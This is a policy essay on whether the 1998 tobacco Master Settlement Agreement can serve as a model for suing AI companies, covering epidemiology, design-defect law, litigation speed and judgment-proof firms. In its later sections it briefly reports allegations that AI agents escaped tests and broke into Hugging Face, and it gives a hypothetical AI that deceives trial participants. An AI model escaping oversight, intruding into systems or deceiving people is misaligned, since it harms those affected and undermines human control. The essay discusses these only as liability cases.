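# Differences between tobacco and AI that limit the Master Settlement Agreement as a precedent

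## How the tobacco settlement worked and why it is invoked for AI

The Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) is a contract that 46 US states, the District of Columbia and five US territories signed with the country's four largest cigarette makers in November 1998. It ended lawsuits the states had brought to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay the states every year, with no end date, and to give up much of their advertising. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) calls it the largest settlement in US history. Researchers and journalists now cite the tobacco case in arguments about artificial intelligence, some as a warning about companies that hide evidence of harm, others as a route that states could take again.

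### From smokers' lawsuits to state lawsuits

Smokers sued cigarette companies for decades, but the companies had never lost one of these cases before the states went to court, according to Greenwold (2019), in *Lessons from the Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement of 1998*, a set of slides for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Juries tended to blame the smoker for choosing to smoke. *A Complex Achievement* (Lester and Cork, 2020) explains that the state lawsuits avoided this problem by moving attention away from the smoker's personal responsibility. The plaintiffs were now states that had paid smokers' hospital bills, rather than people who had chosen to smoke.

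Mississippi's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, filed the first of these suits in May 1994. According to *Tobacco* (Hering, 2018), a chapter of the attorneys general's own handbook, Mississippi alleged that the industry was a cartel, knew nicotine was addictive, could have made a safer cigarette but did not, and conspired to hide the dangers. The state wanted to recover the money it had spent, mainly through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Minnesota sued in August 1994 and added an antitrust claim, alleging that the companies had agreed to suppress research and keep safer cigarettes off the market. By the summer of 1997, forty states had sued.

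Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, point out that the states could not recover medical costs without proving wrongful conduct, just as smokers had to; otherwise every carmaker would owe the public for road accidents. They rate the states' chances in court as poor. There was also a dispute about how to calculate the cost. Smokers who die early draw less in pensions and nursing care, and Viscusi had calculated that cigarettes on balance saved governments money. Mississippi's lawyers attacked this reasoning before the companies had raised it, calling a credit for early death "akin to robbing the graves of Mississippi smokers." The states sued for their gross Medicaid costs, without subtracting the savings.

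Internal industry documents strengthened the states' position. Congress held hearings on the industry's conduct in 1994, and in 1996, according to Greenwold's chronology, the states obtained a mass of these documents and settled with Liggett, a smaller manufacturer. In June 1997 the states and the major companies took a joint proposal to Congress. The companies would pay about $368 billion over 25 years in exchange for immunity from class actions, no punitive damages for past conduct, and a cap of $5 billion a year on what individual plaintiffs could collect. Congress raised the payment to $516 billion and dropped the immunity. The companies withdrew their support, and the bill failed.

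Four states meanwhile settled separately: Mississippi for $3.6 billion, Florida for $11.3 billion, Texas for $15.3 billion and Minnesota for $6.6 billion. Mississippi settled just before its trial was due to start, and Minnesota settled during its trial. The other 46 states signed the MSA on November 23, 1998, and no state's case reached a verdict.

Viscusi and Hersch find no apparent rationale for companies with an unbroken record in court to agree to the settlement. Greenwold's explanation is that the companies feared multi-billion-dollar judgments that would bankrupt them, and wanted to keep selling cigarettes under a payment scheme they could cover by raising prices. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because even a small chance of losing is worth a great deal of money to avoid when forty plaintiffs are waiting and one loss could encourage the rest.

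### The terms

The settlement payments come to about $206 billion over the first 25 years and continue for as long as the companies sell cigarettes in the United States. Each state receives a fixed percentage of the total. The total falls when cigarette sales fall, so the payments work much like a sales tax. Viscusi and Hersch put the tax at 33 cents a pack for 2004 to 2007, and smokers bear most of it. They stress that the payments fit the original complaint only loosely, because a company pays according to the cigarettes it sells now, regardless of what it sold during the years of alleged deception, and would pay the same charge on a perfectly safe cigarette.

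The MSA does not specify how states must spend the money. From 2000 to 2019, they collected $453.4 billion from tobacco, of which $156.7 billion was settlement money and the rest was tax. They spent $11.8 billion of that total, or 2.6%, on preventing tobacco use, according to Greenwold's figures.

The limits on conduct apply to every participating manufacturer, meaning a company that signed in 1998 or later. These companies may not aim advertising at young people, use cartoons, put up billboards, pay for appearances in films, or sell clothing with cigarette logos. They also may not oppose certain state and local laws against youth smoking. A legislature that imposed some of these rules would risk a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects commercial speech to a degree. In the text published by the Idaho Attorney General (2018), each company waives any claim that the agreement's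 provisions violate the state or federal constitutions. The National Association of Attorneys General considers the contract broader in some ways than the powers over tobacco that Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration in 2009. This is probably the strongest reason for a state to prefer a settlement to a statute.

Several clauses deal with information. The industry had to shut down the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research, and the companies may not rebuild the Council for Tobacco Research in any form. They may not misstate the health effects of their products or agree with each other to suppress health research. They also had to keep the documents from the lawsuits on public websites until 2010, at their own expense, but could withhold anything they still claimed was privileged or a trade secret. The University of California at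 San Francisco now keeps the collection. A new foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, received $250 million over ten years, plus $1.45 billion for public education, to work against youth smoking.

In return, the states released the companies from past and future claims over the costs of smoking, "whether known or unknown, foreseen or unforeseen." The release did not cover criminal liability or the claims of individual smokers, who could still sue.

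The four original signatories and the smaller companies that joined them held about 99% of the market. A clause called the non-participating manufacturer adjustment can cut the states' payments when signatories lose sales to companies that did not join, which gave the states a reason to police those companies.

According to the National Association of Attorneys General, US cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and the share of high-school students who smoked regularly fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. It is hard to say how much of this the MSA caused, because states were also raising tobacco taxes and restricting smoking in public places.

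### What kind of precedent it is

In law, a precedent is a court decision that guides or binds later courts, whereas the MSA is a contract that binds the parties who signed it. In the closing clauses of the Idaho Attorney General's copy, each company denies all wrongdoing, and the parties agree that nobody may offer the agreement as evidence in any unrelated case. Because no trial finished, no court decided whether a state could recover its Medicaid costs on this theory.

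Cigarette makers, importers, wholesalers and others challenged the MSA and its supporting statutes under antitrust law and many constitutional provisions. Hering reports that they had lost every decided case by 2018. Courts have therefore accepted that states may make this type of agreement, but they have not held that the states would have won without one.

The MSA can therefore serve only as a model, though an influential one. Troutman Pepper observes that state attorneys general followed its cooperative method in the $26 billion opioid settlement of July 2021. PPC Land's *Meta's teen settlement borrows tobacco's structure and tobacco's flaws* (2026) identifies the same design in the judgment that Meta and the states agreed to in August 2026.

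### How the comparison reached AI

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models and asked a group of academics for policy advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), delivered in June 2025, uses tobacco as one of its historical case studies, with a focus on hidden evidence. By the 1950s outside researchers had tied smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it, but the companies paid for public statements that played up uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive stated. The federal warning label introduced in 1966 was a single mild line, which the companies had lobbied for in place of a stronger warning.

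Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that AI companies should disclose more. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, know more about the risks of those models than outsiders do. The researchers therefore favour rules that make internal risk findings public and have independent experts check them. They do not propose an MSA for AI. In their account, secrecy led to expensive tobacco lawsuits that earlier disclosure could have prevented, so a state that wants to sue would find their case study awkward to cite.

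Stein and Harris (2025) objected in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that the group said almost nothing about liability. They also applied the tobacco comparison to Newsom, likening his decision to commission a study to the "deny and delay playbook" of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. That comparison is a complaint about Newsom's timing, so it is little evidence of how AI companies behave.

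On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state blames ChatGPT for contributing to suicides and mass shootings, and for addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers. Its legal claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares). Florida asks for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) and abatement (a court-ordered removal of the nuisance). The remedies it requests do not mention Medicaid, which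 was central to the tobacco suits.

In the part of its complaint closest to the tobacco cases, Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman know ChatGPT's dangers but ignore them. It alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It also alleges that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI, gave it 1% to 2%, and later dissolved the team. Florida takes many of these allegations from magazine and newspaper reporting, former employees' public remarks and testimony in other lawsuits, whereas the states that sued the tobacco companies had the industry's own files.

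Senator Ed Markey said in March 2026 that Big Tech's "Big Tobacco moment" had arrived. He was referring to social media, after juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta and Google. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* applied the phrase to chatbots. According to the article, the tobacco suits succeeded because the industry knew the risks, suppressed the evidence and sold the product as safe, and the AI suits follow the same plan. This is roughly right about the pressure on the companies, as long as "succeeded" means that the tobacco companies settled.

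### Whether AI companies conceal what they know

One obvious objection to the comparison is that AI companies often talk about the dangers of their products. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies. They note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which name danger thresholds and the steps a company will take if they are crossed. Some commenters on their draft went further, judging AI companies more cooperative than tobacco or fossil fuel companies because they publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their systems, and release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run.

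In April 2025, OpenAI said in its safety documentation that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Cigarette makers in the 1950s, by contrast, paid for statements that played down the dangers of smoking.

But a company that discloses voluntarily also chooses what to leave out. Bommasani and colleagues themselves find "systemic opacity in key areas," including safety practices and the testing of models before release. Florida claims that OpenAI cut corners on this testing, and if its claim about GPT-4o is true, OpenAI treated a framework it had already published as an afterthought.

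A company's openness about risks can also be used against it in court. As evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, Florida cites the company's 2023 technical report, in which OpenAI warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida contrasts this with advertising in which the company told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default." On this theory, a company can be liable for omitting a risk from its advertising even if it disclosed that risk in technical papers. That should be easier to prove than the tobacco states' claim that competitors had agreed to bury research, but it is also a smaller accusation, made against one developer and its chief executive.

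For now, the objection holds against the strong claim that AI companies as a group have run a tobacco-style campaign of denial. It is much weaker against the narrower charge that a particular company knew more than it told its customers. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents, could show whether that charge is true.

Proof of misconduct alone would not be enough to reproduce the MSA, which also depended on other conditions. The states could attribute a large, measurable harm to a single product, and that product's benefits hardly entered the bargaining. The states could take four and a half years to get from Mississippi's filing to the final signatures because cigarettes changed little in that time and money paid afterwards still counted as a remedy. A handful of companies, all subject to American courts, sold nearly every cigarette in the country.

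## Evidence of harm and the benefits of the product

By the time Mississippi sued in 1994, researchers had been measuring the harm from cigarettes for more than forty years. Their work allowed the states to estimate what smoking cost them. Research on the harm from AI is far from this stage, although plaintiffs may not need such research for some kinds of AI harm.

### How smoking research became a bill

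Annual lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, and doctors disagreed about whether tobacco, dirty air or better diagnosis explained the rise. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, ran a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Interviewers in London hospitals questioned 709 lung cancer patients and 709 patients of the same sex and age group who did not have cancer. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, two (0.3%) had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 (4.2%) of the 649 men in the comparison group. Among the male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, about twice the share in the comparison group.

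Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a similar American study the same year. Doll and Hill report that 1.3% of its 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male hospital patients. They also report that 51.2% of the men with lung cancer smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1% of the other patients.

Both studies relied on patients' memories, and people with lung cancer may exaggerate how much they smoked. According to Mendes, in *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement*, this weakness helped the tobacco industry cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer. A cohort study avoids the problem because researchers record people's habits first and then track who falls ill. In 1952 Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society sent out 22,000 volunteers, who enrolled about 188,000 men aged 50 to 69.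 Each volunteer tracked five to ten men, and the researchers collected death certificates for those who died. After 20 months, 4,854 of the men had died, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Cause of Lung Cancer*. Bommasani and colleagues report that the death rate was 52% higher among smokers.

In January 1964 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health doctor, combined seven cohort studies of 1,123,000 men. It reported in *Summaries and Conclusions*, a chapter of its report, that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. This figure is a relative risk (RR), which is how many times as often a harm occurs among exposed people as among comparable unexposed people. The relative risk for coronary artery disease was only 1.7, but the disease was so common that it accounted for 45% of smokers' excess deaths, compared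 with 16% for lung cancer. The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. It considered a causal link to coronary disease unproven, but thought it more prudent to assume one.

A relative risk does not reveal which patients would have stayed healthy without cigarettes, but it can be used to estimate how many would have. Call the share of the population that smokes *p*, and set the rate of disease among non-smokers at 1. Smokers then have a rate of RR, and the population as a whole averages 1 + *p*(RR − 1). Everything above 1 is excess. Dividing the excess by the average gives the attributable fraction, the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

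*p*(RR − 1) / (1 + *p*(RR − 1))

In a hypothetical population where a quarter of people are exposed and the relative risk of a disease is 20, the excess is 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, and the share of cases attributable to the exposure is 4.75 / 5.75, or 83%. A state that had spent $100 million treating the disease could attribute about $83 million to the exposure without examining individual patients. The real figure for lung cancer was similarly high. The Surgeon General's committee cited a 1955 survey in which 68% of men smoked cigarettes regularly, which gives an attributable share of 87% at a relative risk of 10.8.

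In a second invented example, half the population is exposed and the relative risk is 1.1, so the attributable fraction is 0.05 / 1.05, or 5%. That share of a very large bill is still a lot of money, but a state's claim to it would depend on a very small difference between exposed and unexposed people. If the true relative risk in the first example were 18 instead of 20, the fraction would fall from 83% to 81%. A similar proportional error in the second example, from 1.1 to 1.0, would reduce the claim to zero. An error of that size could arise if exposed people were only slightly poorer, older or sicker to begin with.

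Public health experts were themselves wary of weak associations. In *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta (2006) examined how the 1964 report and its 1982 successor judged four cancers. They pooled the case-control studies available at the time of each report and calculated odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when a disease is rare. Neither report called smoking a cause of a cancer if the pooled odds ratio was below 3. For cancer of the oesophagus, the ratio was 2.4 in 1964, when the report did not call smoking a cause, and 3.1 in 1982, when it did. For bladder cancer, the ratio was about 2 both times, and neither report called smoking a cause. Later research clearly linked smoking to both cancers, so a weak association can be real, but a plaintiff who depends on one may wait decades for experts to agree.

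The states' legal argument for recovering these costs was bolder than the calculations behind it. Berman, in *Using Opioid Settlement Proceeds for Public Health*, explains that the states claimed to have been injured directly, so it was no defence that smokers had known the risks. No court ruled on whether totals for a whole population were enough to prove that injury. Viscusi and Hersch point out that the states attributed all of Medicaid's smoking costs to the companies' misconduct, although some people would have smoked even if the companies had been honest. A careful claim would also have estimated the share of smoking that deception caused, but the settlement meant that nobody had to do so.

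### Which AI harms can be counted

People attribute three kinds of harm to AI: injuries to identifiable users, diffuse effects on society, and catastrophes that have not happened. The third kind has produced no patients, so a state has no treatment costs to sue for, as states did with tobacco.

Diffuse effects include loneliness, dependence on chatbots and the cognitive decline that Florida alleges. They are the closest match to the states' tobacco claims because the harm would show up in population statistics and public budgets. Campaigners already describe these effects in public health terms. In SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, calls the situation a public health emergency and adds that "not even the companies building it understand the psychological damage." Her remark fits poorly with a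 lawsuit modeled on the tobacco cases, in which the states alleged that the companies did understand the damage.

The associations found so far between AI use and harm are weak compared with those for tobacco. University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI tools about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression. These are odds ratios of about 1.5, and because anxiety and depression are common, the relative risks are lower. The university states that the findings do not show that AI use causes either condition.

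That caution is warranted because distress may lead people to chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which almost half of the AI users with severe psychological distress turn to these tools for help. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. Smoking researchers had less of this problem because early lung cancer could not have caused people to start smoking decades earlier.

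Experiments can show which way causation runs, but the best-known one had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether having one is worse than having none. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran this four-week trial with 981 adults, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned participants to a text chatbot, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial. But participants chose how much to use it, so this result, like a survey's, cannot show which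 caused which.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a chatbot built for therapy on adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Of these, 106 received the chatbot and 104 were put on a waiting list without it. Depression symptoms fell by about half on average in the chatbot group, significantly more than in the waiting-list group. Staff monitored the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about teenagers using general-purpose chatbots alone. Still, it makes it hard to argue that talking to a chatbot about one's troubles is harmful in the way that smoking is.

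The most widely quoted figure on AI and suicide has no comparison group. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users the company then reported. The number is alarming and a good reason to care how the chatbot responds, but ChatGPT's contribution to it depends on the rate among similar people who do not use ChatGPT. If 0.15% of them are also planning suicide in a given week, the relative risk is 1 and ChatGPT accounts for none of the cases. If their rate is 0.075%, the relative risk is 2 and ChatGPT accounts for half of its users' cases. If it is 0.3%, ChatGPT users are at lower risk than similar non-users. OpenAI's figure is compatible with all three rates, and the rate among people who do not use a chatbot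 cannot be measured the same way because they leave no transcripts.

### What a transcript can prove

When an identifiable user is injured, plaintiffs have evidence that smokers never had, because a chatbot conversation leaves a record of what the user wrote, what the system answered and when. The company may also have logs of which version of the model was running and whether a safety filter activated. In tobacco cases, a doctor cannot tell which cigarette started a tumour, or be sure that a particular smoker would have escaped cancer by not smoking.

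The suits over suicides rely heavily on such records. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a sixteen-year-old who killed himself quote at length from his conversations with ChatGPT. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If that is right, a jury does not need epidemiology to decide whether the company had a warning and what ChatGPT did next.

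Transcripts are also better evidence than surveys. The review of adolescent mental health cites a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure depends on what the teenagers remembered and how they interpreted the chatbot's replies, whereas a court could read the transcript of a conversation.

A chat log still does not show what the user would have done without the chatbot. A defendant will argue that someone who was already suicidal might have died anyway. The developer may have no log at all if the user ran an open-weight model on their own computer. Each transcript is also evidence for only one case, so it is more useful for a family's damages claim or a state's request for an injunction than for a claim for a share of the Medicaid budget.

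Company data could narrow this gap. When a developer gives a new model to some users before others, or adds a safeguard on a particular date, it creates the kind of comparison group that Doll and Hill had to assemble themselves. A state that obtained the records could check whether dangerous conversations became more common under one version than another. Such a comparison would be most useful for showing whether a design choice made things worse, which is a narrower and easier question than whether AI harms the public overall. Ramakrishnan warns, however, that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating risks.

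### A charge on a useful product

Even if harm from AI were well proven, there would still be the question of how much AI benefits its users. In *Social Media Addiction Lawsuits*, Tews (2026) objects to the cases that compared social media to cigarettes, arguing that social media connects friends and families and helps people follow current events, and that tobacco has no similar benefits. Tews also argues that the First Amendment protects what platforms carry, that the alleged injuries are mental rather than physical, and that psychiatry does not recognise social media addiction as a diagnosis.

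Most of these differences also apply to chatbots. The point about mental injuries is the strongest, because anxiety has many more possible causes than lung cancer. The speech argument carries over less well. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. Despite these differences, juries in California and New Mexico found against the social media companies within two months of Tews's article. Frances, in *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, puts the New Mexico penalty against Meta at $375 million.

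The benefits of AI matter much more to the form of the payment. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that the MSA and the four earlier state settlements together amounted to a tax of 40 cents a pack. Such a tax could raise more than a single penalty because the companies had limited funds to pay at once. It also discouraged smoking by raising the price. With cigarettes, the lost sales were a public health gain. The 1964 committee believed that smoking had benefits, mainly for smokers' mental health, but found no way to measure them.

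Researchers have measured some of AI's benefits. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The makers of that software can now fix the flaws, although the same skill would also help an attacker. The therapy trial is also evidence of a benefit.

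A charge on every AI query would fall on these uses as heavily as on a dangerous conversation. Like the MSA's payments, it would not reward companies for making a safer product. This is a serious objection to copying the MSA's payment formula, but a much weaker objection to suing. A settlement could tie payments to particular failures, such as ignored warnings of self-harm, or require safeguards without targeting the volume of use. Governments tax many useful products, including petrol, but a tax on use makes most sense when the harm rises with each unit sold, and nobody has shown this for AI.

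### Safer designs and useful drugs

The usefulness of AI may help plaintiffs in design defect cases. A product has a design defect when its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, even if the factory made it as planned. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that most US courts now apply some form of risk-utility test, in which they weigh a design's advantages against its dangers. A stricter version requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that keeps the product's benefits and reduces its risks.

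Ordinary cigarettes did not fit this law well. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential legal treatise of 1965, stated that good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful. The danger came from burning tobacco and inhaling the smoke, which is also what customers bought cigarettes to do. Mississippi alleged that the companies could have made a safer cigarette, but even that cigarette would have been far from safe, and a court that found every cigarette defective would in effect have banned them.

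A chatbot can keep nearly all of its uses while its developer adds age checks, alerts to parents or a rule that ends discussion of suicide methods. The comparison is therefore between ChatGPT with the safeguard and ChatGPT without it, and the plaintiff does not have to show that ChatGPT does more harm than good. ChatGPT helps with homework and programming in both cases, so these large benefits mostly cancel out, even though they look like the defendant's best argument.

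They do not cancel out completely, because safeguards have drawbacks. A filter that ends every conversation about despair would turn away distressed people, who Gawel reports are especially likely to seek help from AI. A plaintiff would have to show that the proposed safeguard does better than this. This law also may not cover AI at all, since courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods and excluded services. Sharkey argues that AI should count as a product because it can cause harm on such a large scale. Ramakrishnan prefers ordinary negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, partly because it better accounts for a risky activity's benefits to people other than the buyer.

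The opioid cases are the best evidence that a useful product can still lead to a settlement on the scale of tobacco's. Opioid painkillers have medical value, and doctors still prescribe them. Yet opioid companies agreed to a $26 billion multistate deal in 2021, and Frances reports a further $7.4 billion from the Sackler family, which owned the drug maker Purdue Pharma. According to Berman, governments accused manufacturers of overstating the benefits and playing down the risks, and distributors of failing to notice suspicious orders. They did not have to argue that the drugs were worthless. A state could similarly accuse an AI company of advertising a chatbot as safe for teenagers or of ignoring its own warning systems.

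The opioid plaintiffs had better evidence of harm than AI plaintiffs have now, because a blood test can usually show which drug was present in an overdose. But Berman wrote in 2019, before the large settlements, that it was still untested whether governments could rely on total costs or had to identify the individuals who were harmed. The drug companies wanted individuals identified and were asking for patients' records. They could also argue that federal law, which regulated almost every aspect of prescription drugs, overrode the states' claims, a defence that cigarette makers had largely lacked. Federal law regulates chatbots far less, so an AI company would be closer to the cigarette makers of the 1990s in this respect.

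## Slow lawsuits, fast-changing systems and harm that must be prevented

A state with good evidence against an AI company would still need years to reach a settlement. The MSA came 48 years after the 1950 studies of smoking and lung cancer, and 54 months after Mississippi filed its suit. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes themselves until 11 years after the MSA, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The delay led to many deaths, but a rule written for the cigarettes of 1994 still made sense in 1998.

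### Fifty-four months of AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long the people took. In January, METR (2026) reported that the length of task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which covers that update, gives a doubling time of four months. Over the 54 months between Mississippi's suit and the MSA, that would mean:

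54 / 4 = 13.5 doublings, and 2^13.5 ≈ 11,600

If AI agents could complete one-hour tasks on the day a state sued, they could complete 11,600-hour tasks, or nearly six years of full-time work, on the day it settled. If the length of the tasks they could complete doubled every seven months, it would instead grow about 210-fold, to five weeks of full-time work.

The larger number is a poor forecast. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even a change that small matters over 54 months, because a doubling time of 4.4 months gives a 5,000-fold increase instead. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. He finds that task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times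 longer than those OpenAI and Google report from their own work.

Task length also doesn't measure danger. A model that can do a month of bookkeeping unattended may be harmless, while a brief attack on a hospital's network could kill people. Danger depends on what a model can access, who is using it and which safeguards are in place. The calculation better supports the narrower point that a court order about a particular model would probably be obsolete before it took effect. An order about conduct, such as keeping experimental systems off the internet, would stay relevant longer.

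AI lawsuits have started sooner. The first state sued over smoking 44 years after the 1950 studies. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California sued the company four months later. Private suits have moved quickly too. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerns a 14-year-old's suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the chatbot maker Character.AI that October, and the company agreed to settle her case and several others about 15 months later, in January 2026.

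A lawsuit can also change a company's behaviour before the case ends. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in November 2025, while the families' suits were pending, although regulators were also pressing the company. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that companies respond to the liability they expect, so actual awards matter less. He concedes that courts may be too slow to make those expectations clear, and wants legislatures to set the rules in advance.

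So the 48-year delay is a weak objection to suing AI companies, but the 54-month delay is a better one. Even a lawsuit filed quickly can take years to produce a remedy, especially if the defendant fights it. Local governments in California sued paint makers in 2000 for promoting lead paint, won at trial, and did not settle until 2019.

### Why a company would not pay for a catastrophe

Delay matters more when money paid afterwards cannot repair the damage. Money could not repair the damage from a catastrophe, partly because nobody can compensate the dead and partly because the company responsible would run out of money. A company expects to pay at most its total assets, *A*, so when the harm, *H*, is larger, it expects to bear only *A*/*H* of the cost. A hypothetical company with $500 billion in assets that caused $10 trillion in harm would bear 5%.

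*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the incentives of a party that is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In the model, a party spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability of an accident to *p*(*x*). The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, where *H* is the harm from an accident. Under strict liability, a party must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. If its assets *A* are smaller than *H*, though, it can lose only *A*. A party that cares only about its expected costs then minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*, and so spends too little on care. It may also take up an activity that it would abandon if it had to pay in full.

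Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would cut the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.4%. That would reduce expected harm by $10 billion, so the safeguard is well worth buying. But the company's own expected bill would fall only from $2.5 billion to $2 billion, so it would be spending $2 billion to save $500 million.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a party that takes due care owes nothing. If courts treated this safeguard as part of due care, the company could spend $2 billion on it and avoid an expected liability of $2.5 billion. Negligence would therefore work better than strict liability in this example, but only if a court knew which safeguard to require. Courts know much less about which safeguards to require for frontier AI than for products such as brakes.

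The MSA's payments could come from future sales because smoking kills gradually and smokers kept buying cigarettes. A company that had just caused $10 trillion of damage might have no future sales to pay from. Its executives would have other reasons to avoid a disaster, including their own survival, but they have those reasons whether or not anyone can sue.

### Charging for near misses

Weil's solution is to make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into joining it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add that $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million per participant, so that the company would pay for the risk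 while it still had the money.

Courts would have to change their rules to do this. They usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards beyond a single-digit multiple would satisfy due process. The 0.2% is also difficult to choose. At 0.02%, the punitive award would be $200 million, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two percentages. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers regulation, but it does not make the estimate more reliable.

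The proposal also depends on small failures coming before large ones, as Weil acknowledges. California alleges loss-of-control incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests, which suggests that this kind of failure does come with warnings. There might be no warning before a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Weil also favours strict liability because negligence requires companies only to follow established safety practices, and many of the practices AI needs do not exist yet. A company that must pay for harm even when it was not negligent has a reason to develop them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would apply strict liability to frontier developers when their models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, cause more than $1 billion in property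 damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers could not argue in their defence that the model had acted autonomously.

Such a law would spare victims from proving fault, but it would not give the developer more money to pay them, and the bill does not require insurance. A large company could probably pay for harms at the bill's lower thresholds, but the 5% problem would remain for a $10 trillion harm.

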